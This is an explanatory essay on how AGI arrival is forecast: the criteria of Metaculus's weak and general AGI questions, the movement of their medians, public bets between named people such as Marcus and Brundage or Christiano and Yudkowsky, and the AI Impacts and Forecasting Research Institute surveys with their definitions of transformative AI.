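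The Loebner Prize dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. This affected Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which opened in September 2021 and resolved as ambiguous about a month later. The weak question remained usable because it requires a test of the same type, not the medal itself, but someone now has to decide which tests count. Metaculus's administrators have said they take the type to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, since past judges had given the bots Winograd puzzles.

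Language models have passed easier versions of the Turing test. Commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?* pointed to an experiment in which participants picked GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. Those conversations lasted five minutes, compared with 25 in a Loebner final and two hours in the test for Metaculus's general question. A judge with more time can find a weakness and keep testing it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a continuing dispute about whether language models have passed at all and what passing would show.

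The test also rewards behaviour that companies have little reason to build into their chatbots. For example, a chatbot that immediately gives the population of Norway seems less human than one that doesn't know it. A judge can also ask for instructions for making a chemical weapon and see whether the reply sounds like a company's safety policy. A developer could probably train a chatbot to avoid most of these giveaways, but would have to do it just for the test. Nobody appears to have published results from a test that met the conditions of either question.

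### Pronouns, exams and a video game

The Winograd test was meant to measure common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to see what "it" refers to. Winogrande, the larger set that the question gives as an example, was designed to be harder to pass by relying on word associations.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that GPT-3 met this condition. That seems generous, since OpenAI reported Winogrande scores of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both below the 90% threshold. GPT-3 came close to 90% on the older Winograd set, but the question requires a "robust version". Newer models could very plausibly reach 90%, although their developers now rarely publish the score.

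OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT, so the score is no longer an obstacle. Most of the difficulty now comes from the limit of ten exams in the training data, which was meant to exclude systems that had practised on the test. Companies train their models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which probably includes many more than ten SAT papers, and they seldom disclose exactly what they used. A model with a perfect score could therefore fail to meet the requirement. A company could train a new model without the exams, but it would have little reason to spend money on this.

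Montezuma's Revenge tests whether a system can learn from little feedback. The player has to climb ladders, avoid skulls and collect keys for a long time before earning many points, so a program that learns from its score gets stuck. Specialised programs had explored the whole first level before the question opened, but they used far more than 100 hours of play. Mollick named the game as the only one of the four tests that had still not been passed in February 2026.

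General-purpose models have since finished games that look harder, but under different conditions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's experiment in September 2026. The game was paused while Astra thought, and Astra received its character's position along with the screenshots. The position data would break the "visual inputs" rule, and it is unclear whether the pauses would break the "real-time" rule. The run took about two hours of play, or roughly 24 hours including thinking, and both are under 100 hours. A resolver would also need to decide whether a model that has read walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge is still "learning" it.

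### What "unified" rules out

Mollick credited the three completed tests to three different models: GPT-4.5 for the conversation, GPT-3 for the pronouns and GPT-4 for the exam. The question doesn't allow this, because it requires a system integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress while playing the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs behind a single interface.

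The rule clearly excludes a chess engine attached to a calculator, but current AI products are harder to classify. A language model might write a small program, let it practise Montezuma's Revenge for 90 hours, and then describe the results. This looks like one system from the outside, but the program that learned the game can't read an exam paper. The text doesn't make clear whether such a combination qualifies, so the author and his two experts might have to decide.

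### The model car and the general question

The general question's two written tests are the easiest to pass. Developers have reported averages above 90% on MMLU for several models since 2024. Performance on APPS is less clear because developers switched to other programming tests before most of the recent improvement, so a capable model may have no official score. Alvin Ånestrand, who surveyed AGI forecasting questions on LessWrong, also found that AI systems were closest to passing the language and reasoning tests.

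The model car task was meant to add a test of physical skill, and it makes the general question much harder. Assembling the kit takes vision, planning and steady handling of small parts. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could perceive a scene and act on it effectively when controlling robot bodies, including an arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. That is some way short of assembling the model Ferrari, and there seems to be no public demonstration of the full task.

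People disagree about whether the general question is too strict or too lenient, and it could be both. A system that could do every desk job would fail if it couldn't control a robot. The longest conversation in the test lasts two hours, so a system might pass every part and still be unable to carry out a project lasting months. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that it was, although the market was tiny and would resolve on its creator's opinion.

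### How the medians moved

In the early 2020s, the forecast dates moved much earlier. The general question's median was about fifty years away in 2020. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the weak question's median was 18 October 2025 when that market opened. The question had not resolved by that date. The medians then moved later for a while, before both moved earlier again in the second half of 2026.

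| Copy of the forecast | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 30 May 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
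| Metaculus, July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weak question's median moved 16 months later while AI systems kept improving. Much of this shift could come from time passing without the milestone being reached, rather than from growing pessimism. In August 2025, forecasters put a 25% chance on the milestone being reached before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. If we draw straight lines between these points, about 36% of the probability fell before late July 2026. If forecasters had learned only that the milestone had not been reached by then, they would remove that 36%, and the median of the rest would fall around the middle of 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic.

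The same calculation gives a different result for the general question. Starting from the February 2025 forecast, the passage of time alone would have moved the median to about the end of 2031 by late October. It reached June 2033, which suggests that forecasters did become more pessimistic. These are rough estimates, because the true curve isn't made of straight lines and the crowd's membership changes. Between July and October 2026, the weak median moved nearly a year earlier and the general one about two years earlier. The passage of time can't explain these shifts, because it only moves the medians later. GPT-6 Astra came out in the same period.

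By October, the lower quartile for the weak question was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their old forecasts. Forecasting a past date can also be sensible, because the official date is when the qualifying system was first described, and the judges could decide next year that a system released this summer qualifies.

### Unrun tests and unread text

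A failure to run the tests could also explain a gap between AI progress and the weak question's dates. In the LessWrong discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one participant suggested that, if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about when the company would find it worthwhile. The discontinued prize, the undisclosed training data and the neglected Atari game all support this. But developers can also resolve the question with a credible statement, which takes much less effort than a demonstration, and none has made one that Metaculus accepted. Either they have no interest in the question or they aren't confident that their systems would pass.

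Another possibility is that many forecasters answer the question's title and ignore its detailed criteria. In one online argument about the weak question, a participant learned of the ten-exam limit only when an opponent quoted it, and said this changed their view of whether the question would resolve soon. In May 2023 the crowd gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by July 2024, which the Loebner essay described as hard to imagine given the judges' format.

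Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, 41 Metaculus users expected AGI about 1.3 years after a machine passed the silver Turing test. A system can't satisfy the weak question without passing a test of that type, so the weak question's median of October 2027 would suggest AGI by early 2029. The general question's median was 2033. The users may have had different definitions of AGI in mind, and a crowd of 41 can differ from one of 1,800. Readers who quote these numbers together are probably mixing several ideas of AGI.

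Some forecasters also seem to read the resolution criteria closely. One trader on Manifold's 2025 market bet against weak AGI specifically because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule. Asking the same people about each test separately would be the best way to find out how many forecasters do this. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* covered one of the four tests on its own. It closed with a crowd forecast of 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024. A stricter version, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), had a median forecast of May 2029 in October 2025.

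Forecasters on Metaculus can add little to their scores by reading the weak question's criteria carefully, for example by checking how many SAT papers were in a model's training data. The question is open until 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, Metaculus would, as usual, score the remaining time as zero, which would pull even an excellent average score close to zero.

### Why use a basket at all

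A set of varied tests is hard to pass with a single trick. Tuning a model for multiple-choice questions won't help it explore 24 rooms in an Atari game or persuade a suspicious judge that it is human. The criteria were also public years before the systems arrived, so neither enthusiasts nor sceptics could choose tests afterwards to suit their views. Each part is at least more concrete than "general intelligence". Some forecasters consider the Atari game essential, because without it the weak question would mostly test language and school mathematics.

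The trouble is that a basket resolves only when the last test does. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which a system first passes each test, the basket's date can't be earlier than

> max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The resolution date may be later still, because one system has to pass all four tests. Suppose three of the tests each have a 95% chance of being met by the end of 2027 and the fourth has a 40% chance. The chance that all four are met can't be more than 40%, and it is about 34% if the tests are independent. The forecast then depends mostly on the fourth test, which may be the hardest or may just be an odd one, such as an old game that no company cares about.

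The adversarial Turing test has a similar effect on its own. AI systems are uneven, and a good judge will look for whatever they do worst. By the time a system is human-level at its weakest skill, it may be far better than people at most others, including programming and research, which could matter much more. The forecast date for passing the whole basket of tests is therefore a poor guide to when AI becomes important, even if every forecaster reads the criteria carefully. Publishing a separate forecast for each test would show whether forecasters are waiting for better AI or for someone to test a system on Montezuma's Revenge.

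## Bets between named people

A bet has to satisfy only the two people making it, whereas Metaculus needs criteria that work for more than a thousand forecasters. The two can write their own terms, choose a judge and settle early if one of them concedes. Several people who disagree about AI have published such bets, mostly for modest sums.

### From odds to probabilities

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If AI can do fewer than eight, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

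Someone who stakes a to win b gains b with probability p and loses a with probability 1 − p. The bet pays on average only if

> p > a / (a + b)

Brundage stakes 10 against Marcus's 1, so the bet is worth taking for him only if his probability of winning exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus needs a probability above only 1/11, or about 9%. He could therefore accept the bet even if he expected to lose, which is why the post warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

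A footnote also makes Brundage's beliefs harder to infer. Both men pledge to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway and sees no value in Marcus's choice of charity, he still needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. If he thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's choice as at his own, he needs a little over 80%.

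Four of the tasks are ones an ordinary adult might do: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two require expert skill, writing legal briefs without made-up cases and writing bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Brundage needs AI to do at least two of these four to win, even if it does the other six tasks.

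The bettors made the mathematics task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The proofs should now rely mainly on results that formal libraries already contain, but the AI must translate all 20 papers. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of translating all 20.

A panel acceptable to both men will decide the outcome, which can take months. The panel is supposed to judge whether each task is feasible with modest resources (the post suggests $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks), even if nobody has tried it. This avoids the problem of the unplayed Atari game in Metaculus's basket, but it gives the judges a lot of discretion, and they must also decide what counts as Pulitzer-calibre.

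The bet is still open, and no ruling on any of the tasks appears to have been published. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If they were right, a purely financial bet on these terms would lose him about $16,000 on average. Marcus has not softened his general view. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they saw no evidence that AI had met the original standards for AGI.

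### A concession three years early

In the spring of 2022, a LessWrong post put more than a 30% chance on AI reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. In reply, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of these milestones would happen by a set date:

- AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU.
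- A company trains a single model with $1 billion worth of computing, or more than 10³⁰ operations.
- AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS with its first answer.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
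- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 that at least two milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 that at least two would happen by 1 January 2030, so he would profit on average only if the probability of that was above 75%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, on the other side, would profit on average if the probability of it not happening was above 25%. Barnett said when he took the 2030 bet that he expected to lose it.

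The post named no overall judge. Its readers argued mostly about whether the bet contradicted the claim it was responding to. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can consistently refuse a bet that is worth taking only at 75% or more. Barnett replied that the milestones were far easier than AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should be confident of seeing two of them. Critics answered that an AI could be dangerous with only a computer, long before robots could handle dishes.

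A few months later, a new model did much better on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many of them needed only routine calculation. He also noticed that the previous record, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even point of each.

He later found faults in nearly all the milestones, though he still thought he had been right about the dishes. Computing budgets, for example, had been doubling every six months, fast enough to pass a billion dollars by the deadline. The APPS tests sometimes accepted incorrect programs. Many drivers cover 100,000 miles, so one major mistake in that distance was an easier standard than he had realised.

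Barnett conceded in March 2023, although he didn't think he had strictly lost yet. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but that average doesn't show that it passed 80% on all 57 subjects. Besiroglu conceded in December. Helm-Burger accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out better than he feared. In February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning on the original terms. By July 2025, models had passed 90% on MATH and reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, so the pair would have lost even if they hadn't conceded early.

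The result settled little about timelines. One reader told Barnett that he should now accept the three-to-seven-year claim, but he declined because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the world. His median forecast for radical change had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

### The Olympiad bet

Barnett and Besiroglu took their Olympiad criteria from another bet, between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, set over two days. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16%.

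They staked no money, only "epistemic credit", which they measured in bits by comparing the two probabilities:

> Gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
>
> No gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Yudkowsky originally said "at least 16%". Christiano encouraged him to name a higher figure, which would have earned him more credit if he won. Christiano then treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

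The terms came loosely from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems, and left several conditions open. Christiano explained how he would read them on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* before the 2025 contest, which took place on 15 and 16 July. No AI had yet reached a gold-medal score, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*

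Three days after the second exam, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind soon reported the same for Gemini Deep Think, which scored 35 out of 42 according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). OpenAI's model also scored 35, the minimum for gold that year. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

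| Condition | Possible reading | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Defensible grading by the company is enough | Counts | Counts |
| Grading | Only the Olympiad's own graders count | Fails | Counts |
| Time limit | 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Counts | Counts |
| Existence | Built before the contest | Counts | Counts |
| Existence | Capability exists by the end of 2025 | Counts | Counts |
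| Public release | Not needed | Counts | Counts |
| Public release | Open source before the first day | Fails | Fails |

Christiano was willing to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers, while the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's. The difference could have mattered, because losing a single point would have dropped either company from gold to silver. Christiano had said that only fully correct answers would count, but he also said he didn't want to quibble over whether an answer deserved six points or seven.

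The time limit was easier to apply. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement in which OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. Google DeepMind also reported staying within the limit. A year earlier, its systems had reached silver standard but took up to three days on some problems, which would have been too slow to count even if they had reached gold.

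People argued most about when the system had to exist. Traders on the Manifold market disagreed about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Christiano ruled this out. He took "built before the IMO" to mean that the company had written the software, installed the computers and chosen the settings before the contest, and that it couldn't try a hundred systems and report the best one.

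But Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", and Christiano said he would have given that version a probability of about 10%. The July results satisfied both wordings. If a system built in October had instead been the first to solve July's problems, Yudkowsky could have claimed a win under his own wording but not under Christiano's.

Of the conditions in the table, only the release requirement would have changed the winner. The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began, and neither company had published its model. Yudkowsky had objected to this rule in 2021 because it could hide a real capability, and Christiano's version left it out.

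The bettors judged the outcome themselves. After OpenAI's announcement, two commenters under Christiano's post disagreed about whether the result counted yet. The price on Manifold rose from 45% a few days before the contest to 93%. Christiano then confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

Yudkowsky won this bet, though he too had thought the event unlikely. His Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Christiano did well on a separate forecast, which gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. By his definition, that was the sixth problem in 2025.

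Christiano wrote in advance that if he lost the bet, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He cautioned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in, and provided little evidence about whether AI progress would be smooth.

### The raven, the llama and the red basketball

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet that depended more on a judge's opinion. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly. When someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected better models to fix this soon. A commenter called Vitor thought a fix would require a real internal model of the world, and they bet $100 at even odds.

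In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) recounts that he and his opponent agreed on five image prompts, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a stained-glass woman with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

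Alexander said he had won after three months, when Google's Imagen seemed to get three prompts right. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge asked his staff to check. They accepted only one of the three, rejecting the others for faults such as a bell that wasn't clearly on the llama's tail and a ball that looked orange instead of red. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, which annoyed prediction-market users who had put the chance of a pass at 62%. Alexander won in June 2025, when ChatGPT's 4o got all five right. Gwern agreed to count the basketball in that set as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

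The rule was more lenient than "correct in every particular" suggests. A model that draws each scene correctly in one of ten attempts, on average, would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture per prompt and a 77% chance of winning the bet. Alexander thought that the earlier models were partly succeeding by luck, while 4o succeeded on the first try.

The prompts had also been public for three years, so developers could have practised on them. 4o still failed a harder request that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and the raven with its key. Vitor owed $100, but the bet did not settle whether the model understood anything.

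### A Turing test by 2029

The oldest of the five bets dates from 2002. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side at even odds. The $20,000 at stake in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

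The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) leave the detailed procedures to a committee, which appoints three judges and three human "foils". The foils compete with the computer to seem human in two-hour text conversations. If every judge interviews all four candidates, one trial takes 24 hours of conversation, and the rules call for at least three trials.

These conditions have already ruled out one claimed success. In 2014, the organisers of a much easier contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Although Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, he posted a transcript and found the chatbot lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a genuine pass.

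The bet remains open, and forecasts of its result differ. In October 2025, 525 people on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance, on Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Three months earlier, the price on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was 60%. The Manifold market resolves "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so traders have to consider whether anyone will hold the test in time. The bet's wording, "By 2029", could also cause a dispute if a machine passes during that year, although the Metaculus question allows until the end of it.

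### What a bet adds to a forecast

A named opponent has a reason to look for loopholes and resist a generous reading. Alexander set his own test and, without Vitor and the other commenters, would probably have marked it as passed in 2022. But opponents don't catch everything. Barnett was surprised that so few people took his offer, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how weak they were. He looked closely at MATH himself only after he had money and reputation at risk.

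Accepting a bet shows only whether the bettor's probability is above or below the break-even point, so Helm-Burger could have been 76% or 99% sure. Christiano and Yudkowsky also stated their probabilities, so their forecasts could be scored without any stake. But each bet still gives only one outcome, which is far too little to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

### What winnings are worth

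The usual objection to betting on advanced AI is that money may be worth less to the winner. If AI causes a catastrophe, the person who predicted it can't spend the winnings, and if AI makes everyone rich, an extra $1,000 may hardly matter. Let w be the value of a dollar to her if she wins, compared with a dollar if she loses. The break-even condition becomes

> p > a / (a + wb)

At even odds, the bet is worth taking only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 50% when w is 1, 67% when it is 0.5 and 91% when it is 0.1. If w is zero, no odds are good enough. The sceptic has an advantage because he pays only in a world where the money matters little to him. So if few people accept his offer, that is weak evidence that they secretly agree with him.

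A long bet can also tie up money. If Helm-Burger had set aside his $1,500 until 2030, even a certain win would have turned it into only $2,000, a return of about 3.8% a year. Barnett and Besiroglu offered people who disliked waiting a series of two-year contracts instead.

Another remedy is for the sceptic to pay first. Commenters on their post pointed to a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, and Yudkowsky repays him with a profit if the world survives until 2030. This works like a loan that is repaid only if the world survives. If the sceptic pays $1,000 and receives $2,000 eight years later, the interest is about 9% a year. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 6% should prefer the bank, since that loan wouldn't have to be repaid after doomsday either. The sceptic also has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money for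 the repayment.

The objection hardly applies to these five bets. Barnett paid in 2023, when $500 was still useful, and Helm-Burger planned to spend his winnings on equipment for AI safety research. Better image generators haven't made Alexander's $100 less valuable. The Olympiad bet involved no money, and the other two send the money to charity. The objection applies most to the bet between Marcus and Brundage, who agree that an AI completing eight of their tasks would be strong evidence of general AI. Even if one did, a charity could probably still use a donation in 2028.

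The objection is much stronger for bets on extinction or explosive growth, although a transformed economy could also make the $1,000 more valuable to some people, such as those who had lost their jobs to AI. Bettors can mostly avoid the problem by choosing milestones that come early, such as exam scores and medals. But they then face the question Barnett and his readers argued about, which is whether those milestones provide much evidence about the transformation.

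## Surveys that define advanced AI by work, growth or agreement

People who bet on AI mostly choose milestones that should arrive soon enough for the winner to be paid. Survey designers don't have this constraint and can ask about transformative AI itself, but they still have to define it. Some define it by the work that machines would be able to do, some by a rate of economic growth, and some by when a group of experts will agree that AGI exists. The same people can give very different answers depending on the definition.

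### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers to the third survey, held in autumn 2023, from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The questions covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both include an instruction to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

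The researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for HLMI. Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

These dates come from an average of all respondents' forecasts, so they aren't a typical respondent's forecast. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points. They then averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

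### Where the 69 years came from

The survey included an experiment on wording. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, but the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first group and 34 years away (2057) in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

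This effect can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts asked about both events in both ways, but it does make the 2116 figure look less reliable. AI Impacts (2022) asked for the chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the group kept almost all its questions the same in 2023. If it kept those dates too, about half the respondents never gave a probability for any year after 2073. The 2116 date would then depend partly on how the fitted curves extend past 2073.

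The two questions were also introduced differently. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a date for that job, whereas someone asked about "every task" in the HLMI question may think only of ordinary tasks.

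Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The jobs that respondents named don't fit this explanation very well. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. If doubts about robots had caused most of the delay, one would expect more manual jobs and fewer mathematical ones.

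Another possibility is that respondents took FAOL to mean that firms had automated every job, despite the instruction. This mistake is easy to make. In the LessWrong discussion *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, one participant expected FAOL to come slightly after HLMI because adoption follows feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Language models drafted most of that report, and the people who checked it did not correct the misreading. Some of the survey's respondents, who had less time, probably read the question the same way.

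AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving half of a future sample the FAOL question without the list of occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and quoting two points instead of one. Pooled this way, the surveyed researchers' answers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows the uncertainty better than a single year does, but if the two groups had different events in mind, it doesn't forecast either event.

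### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. It had 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
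|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The combined forecast for HLMI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away by late 2024. The gap between the forecasts for the two questions has also shrunk, though their order still makes little sense.

The 2042 date is a poor guide to what AI researchers think now. It was already old when it was published, and the respondents had not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026. The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents.

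The forecasts in these surveys depend a lot on who answers. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Epoch AI describes a survey of forecasts for 2025, answered mostly by junior AI professionals, in which half expected HLMI by 2030.

None of these long-range dates is close to being scored. The HLMI question does not specify who would decide whether machines can do every task. Until HLMI arrives, early scoring will favour forecasts of later dates, as it usually does.

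### World output above 115% of its peak

Growth-based definitions began in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compared advanced AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Cotra's 2020 forecasting model kept the idea but defined transformative AI as software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The comparison conveys the scale of the change, but such a change would be hard to date, since historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began.

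The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to make forecasts more accurate and useful, used a number instead. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines forecasts with the institute, reports that a follow-up survey counted AI as transformative in any scenario where the following holds for the world's real GDP, Y:

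> Y(this year) > 1.15 × (highest Y reported for any earlier full year)

Comparing output with its earlier peak, not just with the previous year, excludes recoveries from earlier losses. If a war cut world output by 20% and output then rose by 18%, growth would be above 15%, but output would still be at 94% of its old peak.

The rule makes it much easier to agree on the outcome, because nobody has to decide what intelligence is or whether a chatbot understands anything. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, and few people would deny that such growth was extraordinary.

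The rule is also very hard to meet. World output could grow by 10% a year for twenty years, ending up 6.7 times as large, without ever meeting it. The Industrial Revolution, the original standard of comparison, would not have met it either, since Britain's output grew by only about 2% a year on average.

The main drawback is delay, because statistical offices publish their first estimates after the year has ended and often revise them for years. If the first estimate were 115.3% of the old peak and a revision lowered it to 114.7%, the resolver would need a rule about which release counts. The world total also depends on how economists convert national currencies, and the one-sentence definition doesn't name a source.

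The delay before growth rises could be much longer. Firms have to buy the new systems and reorganise around them, and regulators may object. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will take less than another ten years to do half of those jobs in practice. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. On those numbers, a forecaster could be right about when the technology arrives and still be waiting in the 2040s for it to affect growth figures.

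The institute's follow-up survey also asked about AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation powered by AI. Comparing the same respondents' answers under the two definitions can show how much the growth rule affects their forecasts.

| Median answer in the follow-up survey | Superforecasters | All experts | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
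| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (the 115% rule) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
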